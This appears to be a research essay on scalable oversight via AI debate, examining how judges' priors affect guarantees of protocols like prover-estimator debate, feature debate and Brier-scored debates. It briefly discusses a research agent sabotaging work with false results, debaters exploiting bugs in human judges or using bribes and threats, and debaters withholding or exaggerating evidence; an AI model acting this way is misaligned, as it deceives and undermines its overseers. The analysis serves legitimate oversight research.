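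A split panel is a different problem from instability, where small changes in probabilities change the answer. The one-judge procedure is very stable even when the panel is split. If two judges in every hundred switch from one prior to the other, its chance of saying yes moves by two percentage points, so *K* is about 1. A unanimous panel can give an unstable answer. If every judge has a prior of 10%, they all reach a posterior of about 53% and answer yes, but with a prior of 9% they all end just below 50% and answer no. The answer then depends on a difference of one percentage point that no judge could defend. Both problems can occur when a procedure takes the majority view of an evenly split panel, because a few changed votes can reverse the result.

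### Rewarding a debater for finding errors in estimates

Doubly-efficient debate requires A to write out the whole argument, which may be extremely long. Debaters can save effort by dividing a claim into subclaims and arguing about only one of them, as in the example of the primes, but a dishonest debater can exploit this.

Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes, and A claims that it is prime. A divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. A quick test tells both debaters that the number is not prime, so both know that one of these subclaims is false. But finding out which would mean factoring the number, and neither can do that. This is the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses it by changing B's task. B, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the false subclaim and only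 gives probabilities. A is called the prover, and the debate has these steps:

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small reward that is larger, on average, the more probability the estimator gave to the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, about right or too low. It also divides the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
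3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which imply a new probability for the claim itself. If this differs from the old one in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains the difference, on average. If the prover named the wrong direction, it loses the difference.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat the process with it, for higher stakes.
5. In the last round, the human oracle answers the remaining small question, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from that answer.

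Suppose the estimator gives 60% to the claim that a method survived three ablation tests. The prover knows that the method passed all three and answers that 60% is too low. If the estimator then gives each test a 90% chance, independently, its probability for the claim rises to 0.9³, or about 73%, and the prover gains 13 points on average. The estimator could avoid this by giving each test about 84%, which is consistent with 60% for the claim. But the prover can then pick one test and answer that 84% is too low, and it will gain when the oracle confirms that the method passed that test.

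In the example of the large number, the prover doesn't know which subclaim is false. The estimator can give every subclaim the same small chance of being false, and the prover can't find an estimate that is far wrong.

The guarantee requires provability and stability. Provability means the prover has some strategy that, for nearly all questions, correctly answers the question and every subclaim in the breakdown. A breakdown is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To reverse the majority, a quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4. An earlier version of the paper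 defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. A July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's own probability and corrects the proof.

If both conditions hold for almost all questions, the prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5*ε* in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, where *ε* is a small error allowance that the conditions have to match. In the Stackelberg equilibrium here, the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then gives its best response. The proof needs this order because it constructs the estimator by testing the estimator's probabilities against a fixed prover strategy. If no stable breakdown exists, the prover may be unable to win with a true answer, but an honest estimator can still keep a dishonest prover from profiting on average.

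In this paper, the human oracle's answers to the smallest questions are correct by definition, and the correct answers to larger claims follow from them. In the training-method example, the prover could split "the method probably beats the baseline" into "the test has a likelihood ratio of 10" and "the prior is above 1/11", where 1/11 is the break-even prior. The conclusion depends on both, so if each is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most 2*ε*. This breakdown, with *ρ* equal to 2, is more stable than the one about the drug.

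The answer still depends on how the oracle answers questions about the prior. The theorem assumes an oracle that gives one fixed answer to each question, so it doesn't cover an evenly split panel. If the oracle were instead a judge drawn at random from such a panel, the estimator could say 50%. The prover would then be equally likely to gain or lose half a point, whichever direction it named.

The estimator's probabilities do, in one sense, give priors a proper place in this protocol. The estimator does well if its probabilities match the correct answers on average over the groups of training questions that the prover can distinguish. If the correct answer is yes for 5% of the questions in such a group, then 5% is a safe estimate. The training questions thus supply a prior, as a known distribution does in the "feature debates" that Kovařík and Carey analyse. But they can supply it only because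 the oracle has already determined a correct answer to each question.

### Proofs that hold for every oracle

These theorems about debate are what complexity theorists call relativising, meaning that their proofs still work when all parties can consult the same black box, whatever answers it gives. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites the view of researchers at the UK AI Security Institute that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

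We can't treat a human judge as a known piece of code. The IP = PSPACE theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Its proof rewrites the problem as a statement about polynomials and checks them at random points, where the inputs can be numbers other than those representing true and false. This works for a known formula, but a person who can say whether a study is flawed can't answer the same question when its inputs are neither true nor false. Debate avoids this difficulty by having two provers compete, so the judge only has to ask the oracle ordinary questions.

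The proof for doubly-efficient debate holds for every oracle, including one with a bad prior. Suppose the oracle applies Bayes' rule correctly to the favourable test but gives every new training method a prior of 1%. Its posterior is about 9%, so the honest debater has to answer no. If the oracle's prior is 90%, its posterior is about 99%, and the honest debater has to answer yes. An oracle with a prior of zero will answer no however many tests a method passes.

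So the proof guarantees fidelity to the oracle. It cannot also guarantee that the oracle is right, because it also covers the oracle with a prior of zero, which is wrong about every method that works.

It is fair to reply that mathematicians shouldn't have to prove that people are right. The theorems show how to check a long argument with a small amount of human judgement, and psychologists or statisticians can separately study how good that judgement is. This division of labour makes sense when researchers can score the judges. For example, they can test whether people notice flaws in studies by giving them studies with known flaws. They could score people's priors against how often new methods later proved to work, but they would first have to decide which methods to count, which is what the two debaters disagree about.

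### From the oracle to the truth

Buhl and colleagues make the same division explicit. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. The sketch has to support the claim that, near equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. Nobody can check all the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with the output of the full argument tree, which they write *M*. Computing *M* would require expanding every argument and counterargument and having simulated human judges decide every branch, which would take far too much computation.

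The sketch therefore needs two claims about *M*. The first, which a theorem about a debate protocol could support, is that the agent's answers match those of *M* or of a slightly perturbed version of it. The second is that these outputs of *M* are true for most tasks. No theorem about debate can establish this, so a company would have to show that branching arguments are a good way to find the truth, that the human judgements at the ends of the branches are accurate and that small changes in probability don't alter the result.

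One worry Buhl and colleagues raise about branching arguments is that people can know some truths only through heuristics learned from many examples. They mention research taste, which may be hard to defend step by step. The same worry applies to priors. For example, an experienced researcher's sense of how often promising methods turn out to work may be a better prior than either debater's, but a debater would struggle to justify it to a judge who lacks the experience.

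The sketch requires a limit on the systematic error of human judgements relative to reality. It does not require a limit on random error, which Buhl and colleagues expect to average out over training. That is reasonable when judges' mistakes scatter around the right answer. But if half the judges hold a 5% prior and half hold a 50% prior, their votes on the training-method question cancel out and the debaters have no reason to prefer either answer. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, but they hope to improve it, for example by letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

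They also limit the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, excluding those that involve value judgements. This removes one source of questions without an agreed answer. The question about the training method remains, because it is empirical and an AI company would want its research agent to answer it.

The existing guarantees define honesty as outputting correct answers, which causes a further difficulty with such questions. Suppose the right prior is 5%, and a debater uses it to answer "no" for every method in the broad class that passes the test. The debater will be wrong on 34% of them, even though it has made the best use of the evidence. In the narrow class, the best answer is "yes", which is wrong 9% of the time. If the company needs an error rate of 1%, no debater, however honest, can achieve it with this evidence.

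The company could instead ask whether the present evidence makes the method more likely than not to be an improvement. A debater with the right prior would then always be correct. But the answer depends on the prior, and a later experiment cannot check it directly, because a method that was unlikely to work may still turn out to work. The company therefore has to choose between a ground truth that honest debaters will often get wrong and one that requires a decision about the prior.

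The UK AI Security Institute's description of the wider research problem assumes a ground truth that is knowable in theory, and it lists idiosyncratic priors among the sources of human error. But if the evidence permits several priors, an unusual prior need not be an error, and a better method of judging may have nothing to correct.

### Protocols of 2026

Newer protocols require less of the judge or make weaker assumptions about the debaters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step of a computation, and the other points to a step it claims is wrong. The judge reads the step's number, then checks the stated result against the two earlier results that went into it. For a computation of about a million steps, that takes 23 bits. The paper's main theorem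 is that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

The ground truth in this work is a fixed function that gives a yes or no for every input, and the debaters and the judge all know it. A prior would have to be part of the function or one of its inputs. The judge could then verify, by reading very few bits, that a debater had applied Bayes' rule correctly to a 5% prior, but reading more would not help anyone choose between 5% and 50%.

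*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two AI models of equal ability, one of them truthful, and develops proofs that need only a single prover. Guan and colleagues make such proofs more efficient by using the judge's control over the machine that runs the prover. The judge can save the prover's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The prover can't adapt one answer to fit the other, because it answers each question without having seen the other.

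Their method applies to computations that are robust, meaning that the result stays the same if up to a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers change. The prover commits to an answer to every question the computation asks the oracle, and proves that its conclusion follows from those answers. The judge then checks a random sample of the answers against the real oracle. If the conclusion is wrong, more than a fraction *ε* of the prover's answers must be wrong, so a modest sample will probably include a wrong one. With *ε* at 5%, a sample of 60 would miss them all less than 5% of the time. In a test based on Irving and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiment, the judge needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, while computing the largest case directly would have taken about 67 million.

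This removes the assumption that one debater is truthful. That assumption is hard to interpret for a prior-relative claim anyway, because the oracle's prior determines whether 34% or 91% counts as the truth. The ground truth is still the result of the computation with the oracle's answers. Suppose the computation asks 1,000 judges about the training method and returns the majority view. If 501 vote yes, a single changed vote can reverse the result, so the computation is not robust. If 600 vote yes, the result stays yes even if 99 of them change their votes. But if those 600 judges all took their 50% prior from the same unreliable survey, the prover can still prove that the answer is yes, and checking its answers against the judges' real votes will find no errors.

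## What does the game reward when the judge's prior differs from the debaters'?

The proofs that hold for every oracle guarantee fidelity to the oracle's prior, but they don't show how much a debater would lose by keeping to its own prior. We can calculate this loss in the "feature debate" that Kovařík and Carey analyse, because it rewards debaters according to the judge's final belief, and the judge starts from an explicit prior.

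### Feature debate

In feature debate, a world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. In the handwritten-digit experiment, for example, the features would be the pixels. The question asks for the value of some function *f* of the world, also between 0 and 1. The game has these steps:

1. Chance draws a world *w* from a distribution π and shows it to both debaters but not to the judge.
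2. The debaters answer at the same time, with numbers *a*₁ and *a*₂.
3. They take turns revealing true features, *N* each. A random draw decides who starts.
4. The judge, who knows π, updates it on the revealed features and reaches a final belief *b*, which is the expected value of *f*.
5. Debater 1 receives |*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|, and debater 2 receives the same amount with the opposite sign.

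A debater does well if its answer is close to the judge's final belief and its opponent's is far away. So the debater with the higher answer tries to raise the judge's belief, and the other tries to lower it.

If *f* depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them without help, and the judge's belief then equals *f*(*w*). Kovařík and Carey conclude that optimal play gives the true answer in such cases. This holds even if the judge has a bad prior, as long as that prior didn't rule out the real world. A judge who thought sevens were very rare would still recognise a seven after seeing every pixel. In the training-method example, though, the debaters can only reveal evidence about whether the method works.

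### Independent evidence

Kovařík and Carey model this kind of question by adding a hidden fact *X*, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. The debaters must state the probability that *X* = 1. The features are independent given *X*, so someone who already knew *X* would learn nothing about one feature from another. Each feature then has its own likelihood ratio, and the judge adds the logs of these ratios to the log of the prior odds.

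The debater with the higher answer does best by revealing the *N* features that support the claim most strongly, and its opponent by revealing the *N* that count most strongly against it. It doesn't matter who starts, because a sum is the same in any order. The debaters can therefore work out the judge's final belief, *b*\*, before anyone has revealed anything:

log-odds of *b*\* = *p*₀ + Ev↑ − Ev↓.

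Here *p*₀ is the judge's prior log-odds, Ev↑ is the total strength of the *N* best features in favour, and Ev↓ is the total strength of the *N* best features against.

Debater 1's answer affects its reward only through the term −|*b*\* − *a*₁|, which is greatest when *a*₁ equals *b*\*. So *b*\* is the best answer whatever the opponent says, and in the only equilibrium both debaters give it.

Suppose each debater may reveal two facts about the new training method. The two strongest facts in its favour are a win in a large run, with a likelihood ratio of 8, and a win on a second benchmark, with a ratio of 5. The two strongest against it are a crashed run and a poor result on code, each of which halves the odds. Together, the four facts multiply the odds by 8 × 5 × ½ × ½ = 10, the same ratio as the single test in the original example. With a 5% prior, both debaters answer 34%.

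Kovařík and Carey define the true answer using every feature, so they would still count some error here if the debaters had left evidence out. If a third favourable fact, with a ratio of 2, stays unrevealed, the full evidence multiplies the odds by 20 and gives 51%. In log-odds, the error equals the difference between the total weights of the two sides' unrevealed evidence. More rounds would shrink this error, but they can't correct *p*₀.

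### A judge with the wrong prior

Kovařík and Carey suggest that later work could model a biased judge by replacing π with a second distribution, π̃, and computing the rewards from the belief that π̃ leads to. For independent evidence this takes only a line. Suppose the judge gives every feature the right likelihood ratio but starts from log-odds *p̃*₀ instead of *p*₀. The debaters' choice of evidence doesn't depend on the prior, and their best answer is still the judge's final belief, so the equilibrium answer has log-odds

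*p̃*₀ + Ev↑ − Ev↓.

If the judge's prior log-odds move by some amount, the equilibrium answer's log-odds move by exactly the same amount.

Let the judge hold the 5% prior, and let the revealed evidence have a net likelihood ratio of 10. The judge ends at 10/29, or about 0.345. If the narrow-class debater answers 0.91 and the broad-class debater answers 0.34, the narrow-class debater scores

|0.345 − 0.34| − |0.345 − 0.91| ≈ −0.56.

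A debater could raise its score to about zero by answering 34% too. This would be true even if both debaters held the 50% prior and the world really had been drawn from a distribution in which half of such methods work. Both would then answer 34%, even though both believed the probability was 91% and were right by the standard of π.

| Judge's prior | Equilibrium answer | Score for answering 0.91 against 0.34 |
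|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | −0.57 |
| 5% | 34% | −0.56 |
| 1/11 (about 9%) | 50% | −0.25 |
| 1/7 (about 14%) | 62.5% | 0 |
| 20% | 71% | +0.18 |
| 50% | 91% | +0.57 |

With the same evidence, a debater can gain or lose more than half a point, depending on who is judging. If the rules allow only the answers "yes" (1) and "no" (0), the score for "yes" against "no" is 2*b* − 1, which changes sign at the break-even prior of 1/11.

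Kovařík and Carey mention another possible reward rule, which divides a fixed sum between the debaters in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is a debater's distance from the judge's belief. This would change the amounts, but a debater would still earn most by moving towards the judge's belief. They also propose detecting when a debate is going wrong by checking whether the outcome changes a lot when the debaters speak in the opposite order. When the evidence is independent, the order makes no difference however bad the judge's prior is, so the check would not detect a bad prior in that case.

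Language models seem to respond similarly to a judge's views. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own*, models tended to defend the side the judge's assigned persona favoured rather than the side they had favoured beforehand.

### What the model leaves out

Debaters in this model never lie about a feature. Kovařík and Carey leave lying out because it doesn't benefit a debater if the opponent can point to the lie and the judge can test and penalise it. This is reasonable for pixels and benchmark results, but less helpful for a statement such as "the right prior is 50%", because the judge has no test for it.

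The judge also naively treats the revealed features as if they had turned up by chance, even though the debaters picked them to win. A shrewder judge would notice that a debater's second-best fact had a likelihood ratio of only 5 and infer that the debater had nothing better left.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies judges who exploit this kind of selection. In its example, a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists know all 40 past cases and want opposite answers. The politician believes that one has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, but doesn't know which is which. Asking each for four examples wouldn't tell them apart, since both have at least four. But the politician can announce an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven-letter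 names, and the economist with 32 cases is more likely to satisfy it.

One of their general methods ranks every possible submission at random, and the higher-ranked of the two economists' submissions wins. If a submission is a set of four cases, an economist with 32 cases can choose from 35,960 sets and one with 8 cases can choose from 70, so the economist with 8 cases wins only about 0.2% of the time.

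A judge could try this on the training-method question by ranking all past methods at random, then asking one debater for a method that worked and the other for one that failed. If any claimed improvement counts as an example, the debater arguing for "yes" wins 5% of the time. If only methods that survived ablation tests count, that debater wins 50% of the time. The win rate matches the frequency of success in the reference class without anyone reading the whole record, but the judge must first choose the class. Heckett and Conitzer likewise take the judge's prior over scenarios as given and measure a rule's error by averaging over it.

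The debaters have full information and can calculate the judge's final belief exactly. In practice they might have to guess it, and the best answer is then the median of the final beliefs that the judge might have. Suppose the company draws the judge from a panel in which 60% hold the 5% prior and would end at 34%, while 40% hold the 50% prior and would end at 91%. A debater that raises its answer from 34% to 35% moves closer to 40% of the panel but further from the other 60%, so it should stay at 34%, even though the panel's average final belief is about 57%. If the panel is evenly split, every answer from 34% to 91% does equally well.

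*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2026 result by Voudouris and colleagues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may lessen this risk. When the correct answer depends on the prior, a jury changes the prior that debaters aim at, and whether this is an improvement depends on the jurors.

### Arguing about the prior itself

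So far the judge's prior has been fixed, but debaters would try to change it. Some arguments about a prior work like ordinary evidence. Suppose the judge is 90% confident that the broad class is the better guide and 10% confident in the narrow class. The judge's prior for the method is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, and a likelihood ratio of 10 raises it to 51%. Now suppose the narrow-class debater shows that the record of ablation tests includes unpublished failures. If the judge considers this nine times as probable when the narrow class is the better guide, the judge now gives the two classes equal weight. The prior rises to 27.5% and the posterior to 79%.

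So an argument about the prior can change the answer a lot, and for good reason. But the result depends on how the judge weighted the two classes before the argument. A judge who started with 1% confidence in the narrow class would end at 49% after hearing the same argument, and a judge who started with none would stay at 34%. The game still rewards the judge's posterior, which now comes from a prior over reference classes. The debaters could argue about that prior too, but the judge would need some opinion about which weights are right.

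This calculation also needs a judge who can say how probable an argument is on each view. That makes sense for a fact about missing records, but it is much less clear what likelihood ratio to give Reichenbach's advice to prefer the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

A bare assertion about the prior is weaker still. The debater with the higher answer wants the judge to believe that the right prior is 50%, whether or not it is, and can say so without penalty. Economists call such messages cheap talk. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) compares competitive debate to Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, which has a "babbling" equilibrium where messages carry no information. A judge who expects babbling about the prior will ignore it and keep their own prior, so the debaters are back at 34%.

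A judge who listens to the debaters may be open to manipulation. Kovařík and Carey warn that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or try bribes and threats, which only have to be believable to work. The reward depends on the judge's final belief, so a debater gets the same reward for moving the prior with a trick as with a good argument.

### Other ways to pay the debaters

AI safety researchers have discussed several other rules for judging a debate. Under the simplest, the judge picks whichever answer seems more likely at the end. One complaint is that this rule may not punish lying, because a debater caught in a false statement can still have the more likely answer. Under a stricter rule, the first debater to say something recognisably false loses, and if neither does, the judge picks the more likely answer. In the training-method example neither debater says anything false,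 so the stricter rule gives the same result as the simple one, and a judge with a 5% prior picks "no".

Under another rule, if neither debater challenges a statement, the judge assumes that its author could have defended it in the remaining rounds. This lets debaters rely on claims that would take too long to prove in full, since a false one would invite a challenge. But a challenge to a claim about the prior uses up rounds without reaching anything the judge can check. When no rounds are left, the judge has to make a best guess based on their own prior.

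A fourth rule scores debaters by the difference between the judge's probabilities for their answers. If the judge gives probability *p*₁ that the first answer is correct and *p*₂ that the second is, debater 1 receives *p*₁ − *p*₂ and debater 2 receives *p*₂ − *p*₁. Suppose the answers are "yes" and "no". A judge with a 5% prior on "yes" ends at 34% for "yes" and 66% for "no", so "yes" scores about −0.31. With a 50% prior, it scores about +0.82. These are the same scores as in a feature debate restricted to yes and no. If debaters may phrase their own answers, the rule also favours vague answers over useful ones, because it is easier for the judge to be sure that a vague answer is correct.

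Under some rules, the judge also forms a prior about the debaters. If one system always answers first and is usually right, the judge learns to trust it. A judge who is 90% confident in the first speaker will side with the second only if the arguments favour the second by more than 9 to 1. To prevent this, one proposal uses four systems. Two give answers, and a coin toss known only to those two decides which is the proposer and which the challenger. The other two debate the answers. The judge then has no reason to trust one answer more because of its author's role.

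Feature debate avoids the problem more simply by having both debaters answer at once. For a prior-relative claim, their agreement is fairly stable, even though both score zero once they agree and so might seem to learn nothing more. A debater that tries 91% while its opponent stays at 34% loses 0.56, so training would push it back towards the judge's posterior.

All these rules compute the reward from the judge's beliefs. A rule that paid debaters according to what later tests showed would work differently.

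### Choosing evidence for a judge who disagrees

A debater may also be able to choose what evidence is produced, for example by proposing the next experiment. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, analyse this choice for a single persuader, the sender. The sender designs an experiment, and a receiver sees the result, updates by Bayes' rule and acts. Both know their priors differ, but they agree on how probable each result is in each state of the world.

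The judge's posterior follows from the debater's by a formula that is the same for every experiment. For a yes-or-no claim, the ratio between their odds therefore never changes, so the narrow-class debater can't design an experiment that removes the factor of 19 between its odds and those of a judge with a 5% prior.

Their main result is that when there are at least three possible states, the sender can gain from some experiment for almost every pair of priors. This assumes that the receiver's action depends only on their expectation of some quantity, and that the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action. The result holds even where no experiment would help the sender if the two shared a prior, and even if the receiver is already more optimistic than the sender.

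In one example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit to the bureaucrat's agency is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects.

| Benefit | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's prior | 85% | 10% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Bureaucrat's prior | 10% | 40% | 50% | 1.7 |

The politician thinks the bureaucrat is far too optimistic, and expects that revealing the exact benefit would cut his effort to 1.1 on average. She can still gain from an experiment that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5, because they disagree about how likely each result is. If the benefit is 1.5, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, only 1 and 2 remain possible, and because he considers 2 five times as likely as 1, his effort rises to about 1.83. The politician gives this second result a probability of 90%, so she expects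 an average effort of 1.8. The bureaucrat gives it only 60% and expects no change on average.

In a debate, an opponent can counter this manoeuvre. Suppose a second adviser shares the politician's prior but wants the bureaucrat to work less. After the result "not 1.5", this adviser would consider it 94% likely that the benefit is only 1, and would ask for a test to show it. Competition can bring out evidence that a lone persuader wouldn't, but it doesn't change the prior the judge uses to interpret that evidence.

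A mistaken prior does not always help the persuader. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) studies a receiver who misunderstands how two parts of a problem are connected. He becomes easier to persuade if the mistake makes him overestimate how often his interests match the persuader's, and harder to persuade if it makes him underestimate this.

A debater who disagrees with the judge can also have a reason to want better evidence. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves that when two people have different priors, each expects a more informative experiment to bring the other's belief closer to their own prior. The result requires some conditions, which always hold for a yes-or-no claim. If a debater's prior is 50% and the judge's is 5%, the debater expects the original test to raise the judge's belief to only 11% on average. The debater expects 38% with a test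 that passes 90% of real improvements and 1% of the others, and 50% with a perfect test.

But if debaters are still scored by their distance from the judge's belief, a coming test leads them to exaggerate rather than report their own credences, because each does best by betting on the final belief it considers more likely. Suppose the debaters answer after the first favourable result, and the company then runs the test that passes 90% of real improvements before the judge scores them. The judge will move from 34% to about 98% if the method passes and to about 5% if it fails. The narrow-class debater thinks a pass is 82% likely, so its best answer is 98%, even though it believes 91%. The broad-class debater thinks a pass is only 32% likely, so its best answer is 5%, even though it believes 34%.

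Alonso and Câmara also show that a sender with a different prior chooses experiments exactly as if they shared the receiver's prior but had different interests. Those interests are the sender's payoff in each state multiplied by the ratio of the sender's prior to the receiver's. For a debater with a 50% prior facing a judge with a 5% prior, the ratio is 10 if the method works and about 0.53 if it doesn't. So the debater will choose the same experiments as one that shared the judge's prior but weighted its payoff 19 times as heavily when the method works as when it doesn't. A company that saw only a debater's proposed experiments could not tell sincere disagreement about the prior from a stake in the result.

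## Does the guarantee survive if honesty means reporting one's own credence?

On the simplest reading of honesty, the debaters should report their own probabilities for the claim, which are 91% for the narrow-class debater and 34% for the broad-class debater. A reward that depends on the judge's belief penalizes at least one of them for answering honestly. Some other rewards avoid this, but most of them need either an outcome to score against or debaters who share a prior.

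### Honesty and truthfulness

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguish honesty from truthfulness, which people often confuse. An AI system is honest if it believes everything it states, and truthful if everything it states is true. They also call a system undeluded if everything it believes is true. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs may not be.

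By these definitions, the safety arguments for debate have mostly been about truthfulness, since Buhl and colleagues define honesty as outputting correct answers. The difference hardly matters when a capable debater can work out the correct answer, because it will then believe that answer. In the training-method example, "probably yes" and "probably no" are both honest, and if the evidence permits several priors, neither debater has made a mistake. "The honest debater wins" then doesn't determine which answer wins. On this reading, a guarantee can at most ensure that neither debater gains by misreporting its credence.

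Evans and colleagues would rather hold AI systems to truthfulness than to honesty, partly because it is hard to find out what a system believes. Since nobody can be right about everything, they propose a standard against negligent falsehoods, statements that a system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. They also hope that such rules would leave room for reasonable disagreement. But this standard needs a prior too, because a flat "yes" to the training-method question has a 66% chance of being false on the broad-class prior and 9% on the narrow-class prior.

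### Two copies of one model

The two debaters may not disagree at all. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network weights for both, so that neither is much stronger than the other. Two such copies start with the same prior, so they will give the same answer if they see the same evidence and report their credences.

This agreement between the debaters is weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a company has no view about which reference class is the better guide, but thinks that any one model picks the better class 70% of the time. If one model picks the broad class, the company should be 70% confident in that class. If a second model, trained independently, also picks it, the odds become (0.7/0.3)², and the company's confidence rises to 84%. If the second model is a copy of the first, the company should stay at 70%. For models from different developers, the right confidence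 is probably in between, because they learn from much of the same text.

### Scoring against the outcome

Suppose the company will eventually run a trial large enough to settle whether the method works. Let *x* be 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score of a report *y*, in the form that Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) use in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, is

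1 − (*y* − *x*)².

A debater with credence *p* expects to receive 1 − (1 − *y*)² with probability *p* and 1 − *y*² with probability 1 − *p*. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives an expected score of

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*y* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is largest when *y* = *p*. So the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's real credence gives the best expected score.

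A debate needs a zero-sum reward, which the company can get by paying each debater its own score minus its opponent's. Debater 1 then receives

(*y*₂ − *x*)² − (*y*₁ − *x*)²,

and debater 2 receives the same amount with the opposite sign. If both report at the same time, debater 1 can't affect the first term. It may think that its opponent is a fool or that its opponent already knows the outcome, but *y*₁ = *p*₁ is still its best report. The same holds for debater 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to report their real credences. Witkowski and colleagues credit Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) with the general form of this rule, which pays each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others.

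In the training-method example, honest reports lead to these payments:

| | The method works | The method doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow-class debater (reports 91%) | +0.42 | −0.71 |
| Broad-class debater (reports 34%) | −0.42 | +0.71 |

Each debater expects to gain (*p*₁ − *p*₂)², or about 0.32, and expects the other to lose the same amount. They can't both be right, but neither has a reason to change its report. So a zero-sum game is compatible with honesty in this sense, even when the debaters have different priors.

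A single payment doesn't show whose prior was better. Over many similar questions, the narrow-class debater earns more if over about 63% of the methods turn out to work, and the broad-class debater earns more if fewer do. The guarantee therefore changes from "the honest debater wins" to "the more accurate debater wins in the long run". The company also learns which prior suits the kind of method it has been testing.

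The guarantee also covers only the number that each debater reports. If the debaters report before they argue, nothing they say afterwards can change their rewards, so they have no reason to argue well. If they argue first, each gains by making the other's report less accurate. A debater that knows about a failed training run then has a reason to keep quiet about it. The company would need to reward the arguments separately.

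### Paying only the winner

The proof also requires each debater's reward to be proportional to the difference in scores. In the original debate game, each debater maximises its probability of winning, which changes the best report. Suppose one debater's credence in a claim is 34% and the other's is 20%. If both report honestly, the first gets the better Brier score only if the claim is true, so by its own credence it has a 34% chance of winning. Reporting 10% would raise that chance to 66%, because it would then win whenever the claim is false.

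Witkowski and colleagues describe a real case of this. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then looked for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no deterministic rule for choosing a winner always makes the honest report strictly best. A forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, but such a rule has only finitely many results, so some different reports must do equally well.

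The company can solve the problem by choosing the winner by lottery. With two debaters, it can set each one's chance of winning at one-half plus half its lead in score. The narrow-class debater would then win 71% of the time if the method works and 15% if it doesn't. Its chance of winning rises and falls with its Brier score, so reporting its own credence is again its best strategy.

Irving and colleagues had a similar idea for a different reason. If only winning counts, a losing debater may take wild risks, just as a Go player who is behind may start a large fight. They suggest that the judge could instead give one debater any score from −1 to 1 and the other the negative of that score. The reward would then vary by degree, but the judge would still decide it.

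### Scoring against the judge

Now suppose that no trial will ever settle the question, and the company uses the judge's final belief *b* in place of *x*. Debater 1 receives (*y*₂ − *b*)² − (*y*₁ − *b*)². Its expected penalty for its own report is

E(*y*₁ − *b*)² = Var(*b*) + (*y*₁ − E*b*)²,

where E*b* is the average of the beliefs it thinks the judge might reach, and Var(*b*) measures how widely they spread. The report can't change Var(*b*), so the best report is E*b*, a forecast of the judge. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, derive the same result for a score that uses logarithms instead of squares.

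If the judge holds the 5% prior, both debaters should say 34%, as in a feature debate. With the panel that splits 60 to 40 between 34% and 91%, the best report is now the panel's average, 57%, instead of the median, even though nobody involved believes the probability is 57%.

Under a common prior, forecasting the judge's credence and reporting one's own can produce the same report. Srinivasan and colleagues show that if one agent reports truthfully and a second believes the report, the first agent's expectation of the second's posterior equals the first agent's own posterior. New evidence might raise or lower the second agent's posterior, but the first agent expects these changes to cancel out on average.

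When a debater's prior differs from the judge's, the credence it expects the judge to reach differs from its own. Suppose again that a judge with a 5% prior will see a second, stronger test after the debaters report, and will end at about 98% or about 5%. The broad-class debater shares the judge's prior, so it expects the judge to end at 34% on average, which is also its own credence. The narrow-class debater is more confident of a pass and expects an average of 81%, so the rule leads it to report ten points less than it believes.

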